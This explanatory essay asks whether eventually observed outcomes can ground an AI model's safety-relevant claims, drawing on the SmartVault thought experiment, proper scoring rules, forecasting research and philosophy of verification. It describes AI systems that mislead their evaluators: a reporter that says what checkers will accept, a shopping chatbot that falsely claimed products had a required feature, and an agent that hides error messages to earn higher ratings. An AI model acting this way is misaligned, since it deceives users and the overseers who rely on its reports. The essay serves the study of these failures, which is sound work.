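# Whether eventual observation grounds all of an AI model's safety-relevant knowledge

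## What a model knows and what people can check

AI models learn a great deal in training, and their developers can check only some of it. Anyone can check a weather model's forecast of rain for tomorrow by waiting a day. But when a model reports that a security camera is showing a false picture, or that a plan has a flaw nobody has noticed, the people who asked may be unable to tell whether it is right, at least when they need to know. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, call the task of getting honest answers to such questions "eliciting latent knowledge". A latent variable, in this usage, is a feature of the world that the people asking do not observe directly.

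If every fact that matters for safety eventually shows up in an event that people can observe, developers could record a model's claims now and score each one when the event arrives. This would ground the claims by tying them to observations, so that the model scores best by reporting what it expects to be true. Whether this could work for everything that matters depends on what counts as checking, and on how a model could pass every check and still mislead.

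### Accessible information

In 2020 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a model that predicts what a person called Alice will say next. Developers can easily train such a model by comparing its predictions with her actual words. But to predict her well, the model probably has to track what she is thinking, which nobody observes. Describing her thoughts would take almost all the same computation as predicting her speech, plus a final stage that turns the model's internal representation into an answer. Training on her speech alone doesn't reward the model for developing that final stage.

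Christiano counted information as accessible if people can check it directly or get it by transfer. Checking a claim directly means testing it with other information that is already accessible. Some claims are harder to check than others, but he simplified by counting a claim as checkable if anyone can test it even once during training. Transfer happens when the simplest model that correctly answers the questions people check also correctly answers some other question, which makes that answer accessible too. For instance, a model that learned a full physical simulation to predict the next day might also be right about the next month. How far anyone can rely on transfer is disputed, and Christiano had doubts. Accessible information is everything people can reach by starting with what they observe and adding whatever they can check or get by transfer until there is nothing new to add, and all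 other information is inaccessible.

He illustrated the distinction with pairs of questions. People can check what their bank statement shows, but that may not be how much money they have, since the statement could be wrong or somebody else could control the account. They can check whether they are coughing, but not what is happening in their immune system. They can see what is on a computer screen without knowing whether an intruder controls the computer. They can find out whether a machine breaks tomorrow and still miss the damage inside one of its parts.

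These pairs differ in how much waiting would help people check what the model knows. Hidden damage in a machine tends to come to light when the part fails, but an intruder in a computer may never do anything that shows on the screen. Another of Christiano's pairs contrasts what will happen tomorrow with what will happen in a year, and it involves no hidden cause. Nobody can check the one-year prediction during training, but only because training ends too soon.

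Time and better instruments sometimes turn a latent variable into an observed one. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give Neptune as an example. Astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it remained latent for all of them until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846, one degree from where the calculations had put it. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that people will ever directly observe every fact they care about.

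There is experimental evidence that models hold information they do not express. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three open-weight language models on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book or who married whom. They measured knowledge by pairing correct answers with wrong ones and counting how often the correct answer got the higher score. They compared scores based only on the probabilities a model assigns to its outputs with scores from a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Measured knowledge was higher with the classifier in all three models, by a relative average of 40%, with a range from 14% to 57%. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The models are small by current standards and the questions are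 trivia. More importantly, the researchers could train and test their classifier only because they had an answer key, and there is no answer key for a fact that is unknown to everyone who might ask.

### The SmartVault

The best-known illustration of the problem is the SmartVault, an imaginary AI security system described in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. The SmartVault guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and actuators. Its core is a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that the camera would show afterwards. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the system searches for action sequences that lead to good-looking footage.

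Many of those sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. The search may therefore select one that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake or tampers with the camera, and the footage will look fine either way. In some sense the predictor must "know" about the fake, since it could hardly have predicted the footage otherwise. Christiano and colleagues do not fully define knowledge here, but their clearest case is a model that correctly predicts an event's observable consequences yet answers "no" when asked whether the event happened.

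The obvious remedy would be to attach a reporter to the predictor, an extra component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers can train the reporter only where people are confident of the answer, so they might use scenes in which a weak AI operates the vault and people can follow everything that happens, including some clumsy attempts at tampering. But two very different reporters would answer every question about those scenes correctly.

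One, the honest reporter, answers with its own best estimate of what is true. In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues call it the "direct translator" because it translates the predictor's picture of the situation into the terms of the question. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the honest reporter finds the diamond's location and works out whether it is inside the vault, in a robber's bag or in another country. The other, the evaluation simulator, answers with whatever the checking process will mark as correct. It works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer. Christiano and colleagues call it the "human simulator", but Friedl and colleagues prefer "evaluation simulator" because the checker need not be human.

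| Is the diamond still in the room? | Truth | What a person concludes | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked: a weak AI stops a robber | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checked: a robber escapes with the diamond after obvious tampering | No | No | No | No |
| Unchecked: a strong AI's plan leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes | No | Yes |

On the checked cases, the person and the predictor are both right. The honest reporter, which says what is true as far as the predictor can tell, therefore gives the same answers as the evaluation simulator, which says what a person would conclude. Both have the same training loss (the measure of error that training reduces), so the data cannot favour the honest reporter. If the people who supply the labels make mistakes, the data favour the simulator, because it copies the mistakes and the honest reporter does not. Christiano and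 colleagues argued that nobody could say which of the two training would produce, and that this was reason enough to worry. They did not claim that training would produce the simulator.

Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the most probable one given the model's beliefs, and a truthful answer as one that matches reality. A model that receives readings of temperature, rain and wind, but not sunshine, can honestly give its best guess about the sunshine and still be wrong.

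### Scoring a stated probability

When a model is unsure, the most informative honest answer is a probability. To train a model to give one, developers need a scoring rule, a formula that computes a penalty from the stated probability and the actual outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace such rules to weather forecasting, where Glenn Brier set out in 1950 to find one that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest. A scoring rule is proper if stating the probability they believe minimizes forecasters' expected penalty, and strictly proper if stating any other probability raises it.

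The two standard scoring rules, the Brier loss and the log score, are both strictly proper. If *p* is the stated probability of an event, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the Brier loss is (*p* − *y*)². The log score is −log of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both.

Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 0.7. If she says 0.7, her Brier loss is 0.09 when it rains and 0.49 when it stays dry, so she expects to lose 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 0.9 to sound more decisive, the two losses become 0.01 and 0.81, and she expects to lose 0.25. The general reason is a line of algebra. For a forecaster who believes *q* and states *p*, the expected loss is

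*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term on the right does not depend on what she says, and the second is zero only when *p* = *q*. Her exaggeration of 0.2 adds 0.2², or 0.04, to her expected penalty. The log score ranks the two statements the same way (about 0.61 against 0.76, with natural logarithms), but its penalty for calling an event impossible has no upper limit if the event then happens.

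Not every sensible-looking formula has this property. Predd, Osherson and colleagues point out in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) that the plain distance between *p* and *y* lacks it. Under that rule, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 0.7 but only 0.34 by saying 0.9, so she would do better to exaggerate.

The algebra holds *q* fixed while *p* varies. This is reasonable for rain, because a forecast does not change the weather, but the proof no longer applies when announcing a forecast changes the probability of the event. The rule also needs a *y*, so it cannot penalize a forecast until resolution, when an observation settles the claim as true or false. A model that learns from claims about the future therefore learns from delayed feedback, which may arrive after people have already acted on what the model told them. The source of *y* also matters.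 If developers take it from the SmartVault's camera, a proper scoring rule rewards an honest forecast of the footage, whether or not the diamond is still in the vault.

### Knowledge that would change a decision

Most of what a model represents would not affect anyone's decisions. The SmartVault's predictor might track the voltage on some wire, which on most days would matter to no one. Knowledge is safety-relevant if learning it would change a safety decision people make, whether it is about the world or the model itself. Christiano and colleagues apply much the same test when they worry about facts that cameras don't show but that would change people's judgment of the predicted future. They consider only questions that people already understand and that have unambiguous answers, so the model must report that the diamond is gone but need not explain how the theft worked.

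A hidden flaw in a plan is one example. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's labels, all of which are accurate. The model then encounters code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to detect. An honest reporter that had spotted the flaw would flag it, and anyone about to run the code would want to know. An evaluation simulator would approve the code because the engineer would.

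The SmartVault example involves a compromised sensor, and this problem has many variants. The data may not come from the camera, or the camera may work perfectly but point at a moving picture of a person. It may also show real people who are acting happy. In each variant the footage looks normal for the wrong reason, and people would want to know that.

People also can't observe the effects of an action that is never taken. The SmartVault compares many action sequences and carries out one. Its predictor estimates the outcome of every sequence it considers, but only the one carried out produces real footage. Whoever decides whether to let the vault act would like to know what would have followed from the others, or from doing nothing.

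The last example is the model's own conduct in a situation that nobody has tested. Developers' behavioural evaluations cover a small part of what a deployed model may meet, so developers could also ask the model what it would do. In this case, it is less clear how much the model knows. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how models from six laboratories, including frontier models, behaved in nine evaluations of traits such as sycophancy and lying under pressure, and asked each model to predict its own rates. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" gave a similar correlation of 0.28. The models also described themselves too favourably, reporting less harmful behaviour for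 themselves than for a generic agent.

These results measure what models state, and Gekhman and colleagues found that models can hold more knowledge than they state, so the low correlations do not prove that the knowledge is absent. There was also something for the models to know about themselves, since in some of the evaluations most of the measurable variation was specific to the individual model. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some narrow self-predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the retrained models were partly describing how they had behaved before retraining.

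## The argument that whatever matters will eventually be observed

Suppose the SmartVault's owner takes her diamond to a jeweller a month after the theft, and the jeweller finds that it is glass. An evaluation simulator trained to predict what people conclude from the camera footage would have reported that the diamond was still in the room. If developers had trained it to predict what people conclude after the jeweller's visit, it would have had to report that the diamond was gone, as the honest reporter would have in either case.

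So waiting seems to avoid the problem of latent knowledge. On questions like this one, the two reporters disagree only when the people checking are wrong, and people are usually wrong less often once they have seen the consequences. The people checking don't need to follow the vault's plan or interpret the model's internal computation. The owner can have the stone tested even if she could never have worked out how the thief did it.

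Stated in full, this hopeful reply has five premises:

1. Every fact that matters for safety makes a difference to some observable event.
2. People observe that event while they can still act on it.
3. The observation settles the claim, including claims about actions that nobody took.
4. The model cannot bring about the observation that vindicates it.
5. A model trained on settled claims also answers honestly on unsettled ones.

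This argument is a reconstruction. The researchers discussed below have produced evidence for parts of it, but none defends the whole.

Under premises 1 to 3, the outcome *y* that a scoring rule needs exists, arrives while it is still useful, and is the outcome that the claim was about. Premise 4 rules out cases where the model chooses *y* to suit its forecast. Otherwise, a model that predicts an alarm at noon could set off the alarm and get a perfect score without knowing whether there would be a burglary. Premise 4 must also rule out forecasts that change an event because people hear them. If all four premises hold, then under a strictly proper scoring rule the model gets its best expected score by reporting its actual beliefs on every claim that developers score.

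Premise 5 is about unscored claims, including those that have no outcome yet and those that never will. Even if every claim were eventually scored, people need the model's answer now, so they depend on what it learned from earlier claims.

The discovery of Neptune is the model case for this argument. The planet disturbed the orbit of Uranus, and its light reached Galle's telescope. Nobody was in danger while the astronomers waited. They had predicted a position in the sky, so anyone with a good enough telescope could check it, and their calculations could not affect where the planet was. Friedl and colleagues represent the telescope as an extra input to the astronomer's decision, and they note that AI developers sometimes also make a latent variable observable so that they can give better training feedback.

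Neptune gives much less support to premise 5. Success with one planet was a reason to trust the same method elsewhere, but an equation gives the same answer whether or not somebody is going to check it, and an AI model might not. Examples like this one are also a biased sample, because a list of latent variables that later became observable leaves out those that never did.

### How much observation is enough

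The claim that whatever matters will eventually be observed comes in three strengths, and they need different things from the premises.

The most ambitious version of the argument is that people eventually observe every safety-relevant fact. This requires premises 1 to 4 to hold without exception, so a single important fact that leaves no trace, or that people discover too late, is a counterexample. But this version relies least on premise 5, because honesty only has to carry over from claims people have already settled to claims they will settle later.

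A more modest version of the argument is that every kind of question has enough observed instances. Engineers can cut open some sealed parts, rather than all of them, and train a model on what they find. Premises 1 to 4 then need to hold only for the sample, but premise 5 has to cover everything outside it. Much depends on what counts as a kind. "Is the diamond still in the room?" is one kind of question if we classify by wording, but if we classify by how the evidence could mislead, a clumsy robbery and a perfect fake are different kinds, and people may have settled only instances of the clumsy robbery. Random audits would help, since a model that can't predict which vaults the auditors will open has to treat them all alike. But auditors can sample only facts that they could establish.

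The least ambitious version is that people observe enough to make good decisions. They may never learn some facts, provided that the resulting mistakes are tolerable, much as a bank can survive a certain amount of fraud. (Christiano calls a situation "low-stakes" when no small number of decisions matters much.) People can also rely less on premise 5 by rejecting any plan whose safety depends on claims they will never be able to check, but some of those plans would have been good, and doing nothing can be dangerous too. This version still requires timely observation, since a mistake is usually tolerable only if people find it before it grows. People also need some idea of how bad the things they have missed could be in order to know that they have observed enough.

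| Premise | People observe every fact | People observe enough instances of every kind | People observe enough for good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The fact makes an observable difference | For every fact | For a sample of each kind | For facts that are costly to miss |
| 2. People observe it in time | For every fact | Before they rely on similar answers | Before the harm becomes irreversible |
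| 3. The observation settles the claim | For every claim | For the sample | For claims behind costly choices |
| 4. The model can't produce the observation | For every claim | For the sample | For claims behind costly choices |
| 5. Honesty transfers to unsettled claims | To claims awaiting an outcome | To all other instances of each kind | As far as people act on unsettled answers |

### Training on how events turned out

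The most direct evidence for the argument comes from forecasting. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict news events and rewarded it according to what happened. They used past events so that they would not have to wait for outcomes. They set a cutoff date for a collection of news articles, generated a yes-or-no question about something that might happen afterwards, and showed the model only articles published up to the cutoff. A separate language model, which stayed fixed during training, then read later news and decided the outcome. Every event in the training set resolved after the period covered by the forecasting model's original training data, so the model could not have memorized the answers.

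The forecasting model was Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. It reasoned to a probability four separate times for each question. Turtel and colleagues gave each attempt a log score, compared it with the average of the four, and adjusted the model to make the reasoning behind the better attempts more likely. On a single question, this favours whichever attempt gave the highest probability to what happened, even if it was only lucky. Over thousands of questions, though, overconfidence lowers the total score, because the scoring rule is proper. They also kept every stated probability between 0.001 and 0.999, which limits the log score's otherwise unbounded penalty.

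They trained on 5,120 questions, with cutoff dates from July 2024 to January 2025. They then tested the model on later questions: 500 made in the same way and 293 written by people for Metaculus, a forecasting platform. On the Metaculus questions, the Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so the untrained model was barely better than that. Asking the untrained model seven times and taking the median only lowered the score to 0.239, and a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. Calibration also improved, as the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from about 0.22 to 0.10. On the 500 machine-made questions, the Brier score fell from 0.243 to 0.198.

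Delayed feedback can teach a model to state better probabilities, and a few thousand questions with known outcomes are enough to make a large difference. The researchers have a commercial interest in this conclusion because they work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells this kind of training data, but they have published the model and the data for others to test.

The choice of questions is the bigger limitation. Turtel and colleagues discarded any question that the second model could not resolve with high confidence, and the remaining forecasts were for events days to several weeks ahead. An observable outcome therefore soon settled every remaining question. They also assume that outcomes lie "outside the model's control". That was true of events that had already happened, but they did not test training on live forecasts, where the model's answers might affect the events. They thus assumed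 premises 1 to 4 and measured how well scoring works when those premises hold.

It offers some support for premise 5, because training on machine-made questions improved the model's answers to questions written by people. But the questions written by people had been settled too. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from knowledge the model already had. The small amount of training needed suggests that the model already knew much of what was relevant, but the model may instead have become better at weighing news. Neither explanation involves a model that knew the answer and gave a different one.

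### Ratings given after the consequences

Research on chatbots that give advice deals more directly with misleading answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, rewards the answers that people rate highly. People usually rate a conversation as soon as it ends, so if they wanted help with a decision, their rating depends on how well they expect the decision to turn out. A chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared these immediate ratings with ratings given after the outcome.

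In the main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The chatbot can see a full table of features, but the customer has to ask about them. A customer who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one who buys a product without the feature they require gets −1. A customer who buys a suitable product gets the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price they paid, so the best possible result is 1. During training, a larger language model played the customer, simulated what happened after the purchase and gave the ratings, because making real people live through bad purchases would have been costly and ethically awkward.

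When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose during training while their utility fell below zero. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and this chatbot falsely claimed that two of the three televisions had it. A chatbot trained on ratings given after the simulated purchase told the customer that none did.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. The participants rated the conversation once after making their decision and again after the buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements.

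| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to keep or return the item | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People were about equally happy with the two chatbots when they made their decisions, although one was misleading many of them, and the difference became clear only from the outcome. This is good evidence for the core of the hopeful reply, because delaying the rating stopped it from rewarding misleading answers.

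The outcomes used in training were simulated, however. Liang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that hindsight reduces the incentive to mislead even if the outcomes come from the AI's own model of the world, provided that what the chatbot told the customer doesn't influence the simulation. The simulation may contain errors, but the chatbot can't improve its rating by persuading the customer to believe them, so the training design satisfies a version of premise 4.

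But the design doesn't help with facts that are missing from the simulation. In the shopping experiment, somebody had already written down which televisions had 8K resolution. Nobody has a table like that for the SmartVault, and a simulated jeweller with no information about the switch will say the fake is genuine. A real jeweller can find out something nobody in the building knew. Liang and colleagues warn that simple simulations may fail to capture long, multi-stage processes.

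Their results also bear on premise 5. After training only on shopping conversations, the model that had received hindsight ratings did better on unrelated tests of invented facts, flattery and privacy. Its average score on one set of tests for invented facts rose from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings left it at 0.43. The improvement in flattery was smaller. The models were small by current standards, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Honesty did spread beyond shopping, but the researchers could test for it only on questions with known answers.

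### How far ahead the evidence reaches

AI systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this in *Not So Fast*, pointing out that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, without the discussion and updating that usually improve their accuracy. The institute had listed the age of the human forecasts among its caveats.

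Metaculus's tournaments don't have that problem, because ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same new questions as two teams. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won. Metaculus reported that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put them at −0.26 in the latest round, a gap far too small to be statistically significant, though professionals still took the top four individual places. In September, an AI also won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a separate contest open to people and bots, according to the Hindustan Times report *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, in the newsletter Telling the Future, likened such tournament successes to exhibition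 results, even though the newsletter's author works with an AI forecasting company.

A good score does not show where a forecast came from. Good Judgment pointed to the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown. A model that copies a well-informed market may be giving its honest best estimate, and a proper scoring rule will reward it. But its record is then weak evidence of how well it would forecast its own plans, which have no market.

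All of these results also concern the near future. The spring tournament opened in January, and all its questions had resolved by the end of May. ForecastBench adds a system to its main ranking 50 days after it submits forecasts, and Good Judgment noted in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the questions resolved so far were mostly those with the shortest horizons. Accuracy at 50 days may not hold at longer horizons. The Hindustan Times report cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead distinguished events that would happen from those that would not about as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. That is impressive for the superforecasters, but it also shows how much harder forecasting becomes as the horizon lengthens.

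Forecasting researchers study short horizons because, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts it, scientists don't want to wait fifty years for a result. Turtel and colleagues' method can't shorten such a wait by much, because the events it uses must come after the model's original training data ends. To train on thirty-year forecasts this way, developers would need a model that had learned nothing about the last thirty years.

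According to the same article, forecasters, both human and AI, are unusually bad at predicting AI itself and have underestimated its progress every year. Some experts consulted for the article doubt that forecasters have a special problem with AI. They suggest that because AI capabilities tend to advance together, the many failed forecasts may amount to one large error. If they are right, the forecasters' record is less worrying, but the case for learning from outcomes is weaker, because a hundred settled claims can provide far fewer than a hundred independent checks when one underlying trend decides them all.

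Simulated worlds are one way to get outcomes sooner. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) give forecasters a report on a game of Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations, and ask about its future. They then continue the game and score the answers. They can ask about any point in the game's future and collect examples of events that are rare in reality. But this method settles only claims about Freeciv, so anyone who relies on the results for claims about the world is relying on premise 5 again.

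A model might still answer honestly about distant claims that have no score yet, if it expected a score eventually and cared about getting a good one. This differs from the training described above, in which past scores shape the model whether or not it cares about future ones. In 2021 Christiano called reliance on incentives for very long-term predictions "basically a dead end". He said this in passing, in a post about another problem, and gave no argument for it there, so it is only an experienced researcher's opinion. One clear difficulty is that developers who promise a score in thirty years have to keep both the record of the claim and the power to reward or penalize the model until then. A model that expected them to lose that power sooner would have no reason to answer honestly for the sake of the score.

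## Whether every fact that matters leaves a trace

Every question in those forecasting tests had an answer that somebody could look up. Premise 1 of the hopeful argument is the much broader claim that every fact that matters for safety affects some observable event. It can be false, or true but useless, in at least four kinds of case.

Some facts make no observable difference. Suppose a guard copies the key to the diamond vault, carries the copy around for a week, then loses his nerve and drops it into the sea without telling anyone. The owner would have changed the lock if she had known, so the fact was safety-relevant, even though by luck no theft followed. But nothing that she or anyone else later sees depends on it, so a model that had information about the copy and didn't report it would never get a worse score for the omission.

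In other cases people see the difference but can't tell what caused it. Suppose a factory's emissions cause ten extra cancers a year in a region that normally has about 5,000. Chance alone moves the total by about 70 in a typical year, so ten more don't stand out, and no doctor can say which ten patients would otherwise have stayed well. People may also lack the skill to understand what they observe. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone operator who receives the same laser measurements of the surroundings as the drone but can't interpret them, so the drone may have a much better estimate of an obstacle's shape.

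A trace can also disappear before anyone looks at it. Many computer systems overwrite their logs after a few weeks, so if an intruder broke in during March and the logs go back only to May, the record that would have shown the break-in is gone. The break-in may still make some difference to the world, but people can't infer it from that difference, just as they can't reconstruct a burned letter from its smoke. Premise 1 therefore has to mean that people could work back from the observable difference to the fact, which is stronger than its literal meaning.

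Finally, some facts matter in themselves, not only because of what they lead to. A care-home resident who smiles at every visitor may be content, or may have learned that complaining is useless. Anyone deciding whether to leave an AI system in charge of the home would want to know which. There will often be other evidence, such as what she tells a friend, but even if two residents behaved identically for the rest of their lives, it would matter that one of them was miserable. One can at least argue that the copied key did no harm if nobody ever notices the danger, but the resident's misery is itself a harm, whether or not anyone notices it.

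### Whether untraceable facts are facts at all

Some philosophers have tied truth or meaning so closely to observation that untraceable facts might seem impossible. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer defended the verification principle, on which a sentence about the world is meaningful only if experience could bear on whether it is true. The strong version requires that experience could verify the sentence conclusively. According to EBSCO's *Language, Truth, and Logic by Alfred Jules Ayer*, Ayer rejected this version because no empirical evidence is completely conclusive, so it would make every empirical statement meaningless. He also wanted general scientific laws and statements about the past to count as meaningful. The weak version, in the wording of *Logical Positivism*, requires only that "some possible sense-experience should be relevant" to whether the sentence is true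 or false.

Ayer's example was the claim that there are mountains on the far side of the moon. No rocket could take him there to look, but he knew what he would have to see if he got there, so he counted the claim as verifiable in principle and therefore meaningful. A Soviet probe photographed the far side in 1959, so observation eventually confirmed this claim, as it did with Neptune. But the claim would have met Ayer's standard even if nothing had ever been sent there, because he required only that an observation be possible. Premise 1 requires that the observation actually happen. "The guard copied the key" passes Ayer's test because somebody could have caught him doing it.

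The principle might do more to dismiss the worry about the care home. A strict verificationist could say that two residents do not differ if no possible observation would distinguish them, but few people with a parent in the home would find this reassuring.

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce came closer to premise 1. He held that our idea of a thing is only our idea of its effects on the senses. He imagined a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and burns up before anything else touches it, and concluded that calling it soft would be awkward but not false. He defined the truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". If he is right, inquiry that went on long enough would uncover every truth.

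Peirce himself raised the obvious objection that history is full of small facts everyone has forgotten, and that some ancient books have no surviving copies. He admitted that no number is large enough to express how far the unknown exceeds the known. But he thought it "unphilosophical" to suppose that investigation would never answer a particular question with a clear meaning. He pointed out that, not long before, no one would have said people could find out what the stars are made of, and that no one could say what science might achieve in a million years, or a billion.

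The stars are a favourable example, because their light was still arriving when somebody worked out how to analyse it. Once the last copy of a book has rotted away, there may be nothing left for a better method to analyse. Peirce also allowed that human perversity could delay agreement indefinitely, and could even make everyone accept some arbitrary proposition for as long as the human race lasts. The truth would then be what another race of investigators would believe after we died out. This may rescue his definition of truth, but developers can't train a model on conclusions reached after human extinction.

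### Fitch's argument

In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a short argument that some truths cannot be known, however long people investigate. It assumes that anyone who knows two things are both true knows each of them, and that nobody can know something false.

1. Suppose that *p* is true and nobody ever knows it.
2. Then "*p* is true and nobody ever knows that *p*" is also true. Call this longer statement *q*.
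3. Suppose that somebody does know *q*. Then she knows its first half, so she knows *p*.
4. Since nobody can know something false, the second half of *q* must be true as well, so nobody ever knows *p*.
5. She would have to know *p* and not know it, which is impossible. So nobody can know *q*.

One unknown truth is therefore enough to produce an unknowable one. Anyone who holds that every truth could be known has to say that every truth is known by someone at some time. But it is hard to believe that anyone ever knows how many leaves were on a tree that fell in an empty forest. Some philosophers have replied by restricting the claim to truths that people could know without contradiction. This is a reasonable repair to a theory of truth, but it doesn't help a premise meant to cover every fact that matters.

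Fitch's argument can be extended to AI training, though this extension is not a published result. Let *p* be "someone tampered with this sensor", so that *q* is "someone tampered with this sensor, and no one will ever find out". People can establish that *q* is false, either by showing that nobody tampered with the sensor or by discovering the tampering, but never that it is true. So whenever a claim of this form is scored, the outcome *y* is 0.

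If a model honestly reports a probability of 5% for *q*, its Brier loss is 0.05², or 0.0025, whenever the report is scored, whereas a report of 0% would have no loss. Training on settled claims would therefore teach the model to call undiscovered tampering impossible, even though the scoring rule is strictly proper. The proof that honest reports minimize expected loss assumes that the outcome is always observed, or at least that whether it is observed doesn't depend on what it is.

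Developers could avoid the odd statement *q* by asking whether someone tampered with the sensor, and investigate if the model answers yes. But this question has much the same problem. When tampering remains undiscovered, people either never score the claim or wrongly record that there was no tampering. Like any wrong label, that record favours the evaluation simulator.

Fitch's argument rules out the most ambitious version of the hopeful reply, that people eventually observe every safety-relevant fact. It doesn't show that many such facts are unknowable, or that any of the unknowable ones is dangerous.

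### Caring about what nobody will observe

The care-home example is less unusual than it may seem. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that most of what people value consists of latent variables. He models a person as choosing actions to maximize her expected utility, E[*u*(*X*)], where *X* stands for all the variables in her picture of the world and *u* measures how good she would consider the result. Her observations are only a small part of *X*. She cares mainly about other people and objects, which she infers from what she sees and hears, and she wants other people to be happy, not just to look happy to her.

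This mathematics doesn't require her ever to learn the value of *u*. She may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily somewhere, and never find out. In a later comment, Wentworth gives the example of someone who pays to have their name engraved on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. If a worker omits the name, the customer has lost what they paid for and will probably never know.

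He says he arrived at this idea by reading about how companies assign credit and blame. Sometimes nobody can tell whose mistake it was, even in hindsight. For the same reason, people can't bet on a question if they will never find out the answer. Scoring a model on eventual outcomes is very similar to betting.

Wentworth also describes how training could go wrong. An AI system shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, there is a genocide in a remote country. If she doesn't notice it, she ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. If she does notice it, that is probably because one of the pictures shows a news report about mass graves, and the system may learn that she wants mass killings kept out of the news. Watching her behavior wouldn't correct this, because her choices depend on what she believes about the world. The system also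 couldn't learn from her choices how much she values the happiness of people she can't affect.

A commenter on the essay objected that a highly capable AI would understand what people mean. Wentworth replied that this isn't enough, because developers still need a training signal that rewards the AI for doing what they mean. That seems right, and the gap between understanding what people mean and doing it is the same as the gap between the information in the SmartVault's predictor and the answers its reporter gives.

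People sometimes care about things a model can't know because there is no fact to know. Wentworth's example is a person who cares whether ghosts are happy, if there are no ghosts. Happiness in living people is different, because what they say and do is usually decent evidence of how they feel. A later summary, *the pointers problem distilled*, therefore goes too far for most practical purposes when it lists a person's inner experience of happiness among data that are by nature impossible to acquire. But words and behavior stop being good evidence when something selects for people who look happy, as can happen when an AI system is trained on how happy people look.

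### Raters who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when people train an AI system by rating behaviour they only partly see. In one example, an agent installs two software packages and a person judges its work from a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so if the log doesn't mention the second package, the person can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. If she isn't suspicious enough, she rates a hidden failure above a visible one, and the agent learns to hide its errors.

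Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They define it by comparing *G*, the true value of what the agent did, with *G*obs, the value a person would estimate from what she sees. The overestimation error is *G*obs − *G* when that is positive, and zero otherwise. An agent shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher than it would be under the best possible behaviour, and the agent looks better as a result.

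Lang and colleagues call the opposite failure overjustification. In their second example, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds. A suspicious person assumes that the agent skipped the step, so the agent learns to produce a long, detailed log that she would rather not have to read. She then underestimates its work less, but the result is worse for her. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends her whole weekly hour with her adviser proving how hard she worked, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

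They prove that the agent must show at least one of these failures if what people see is fully determined by what happened and training favours other behaviour over the behaviour that is really best. Waiting would help with the hidden error, as it did in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, because the user will find out when she tries to run the missing package.

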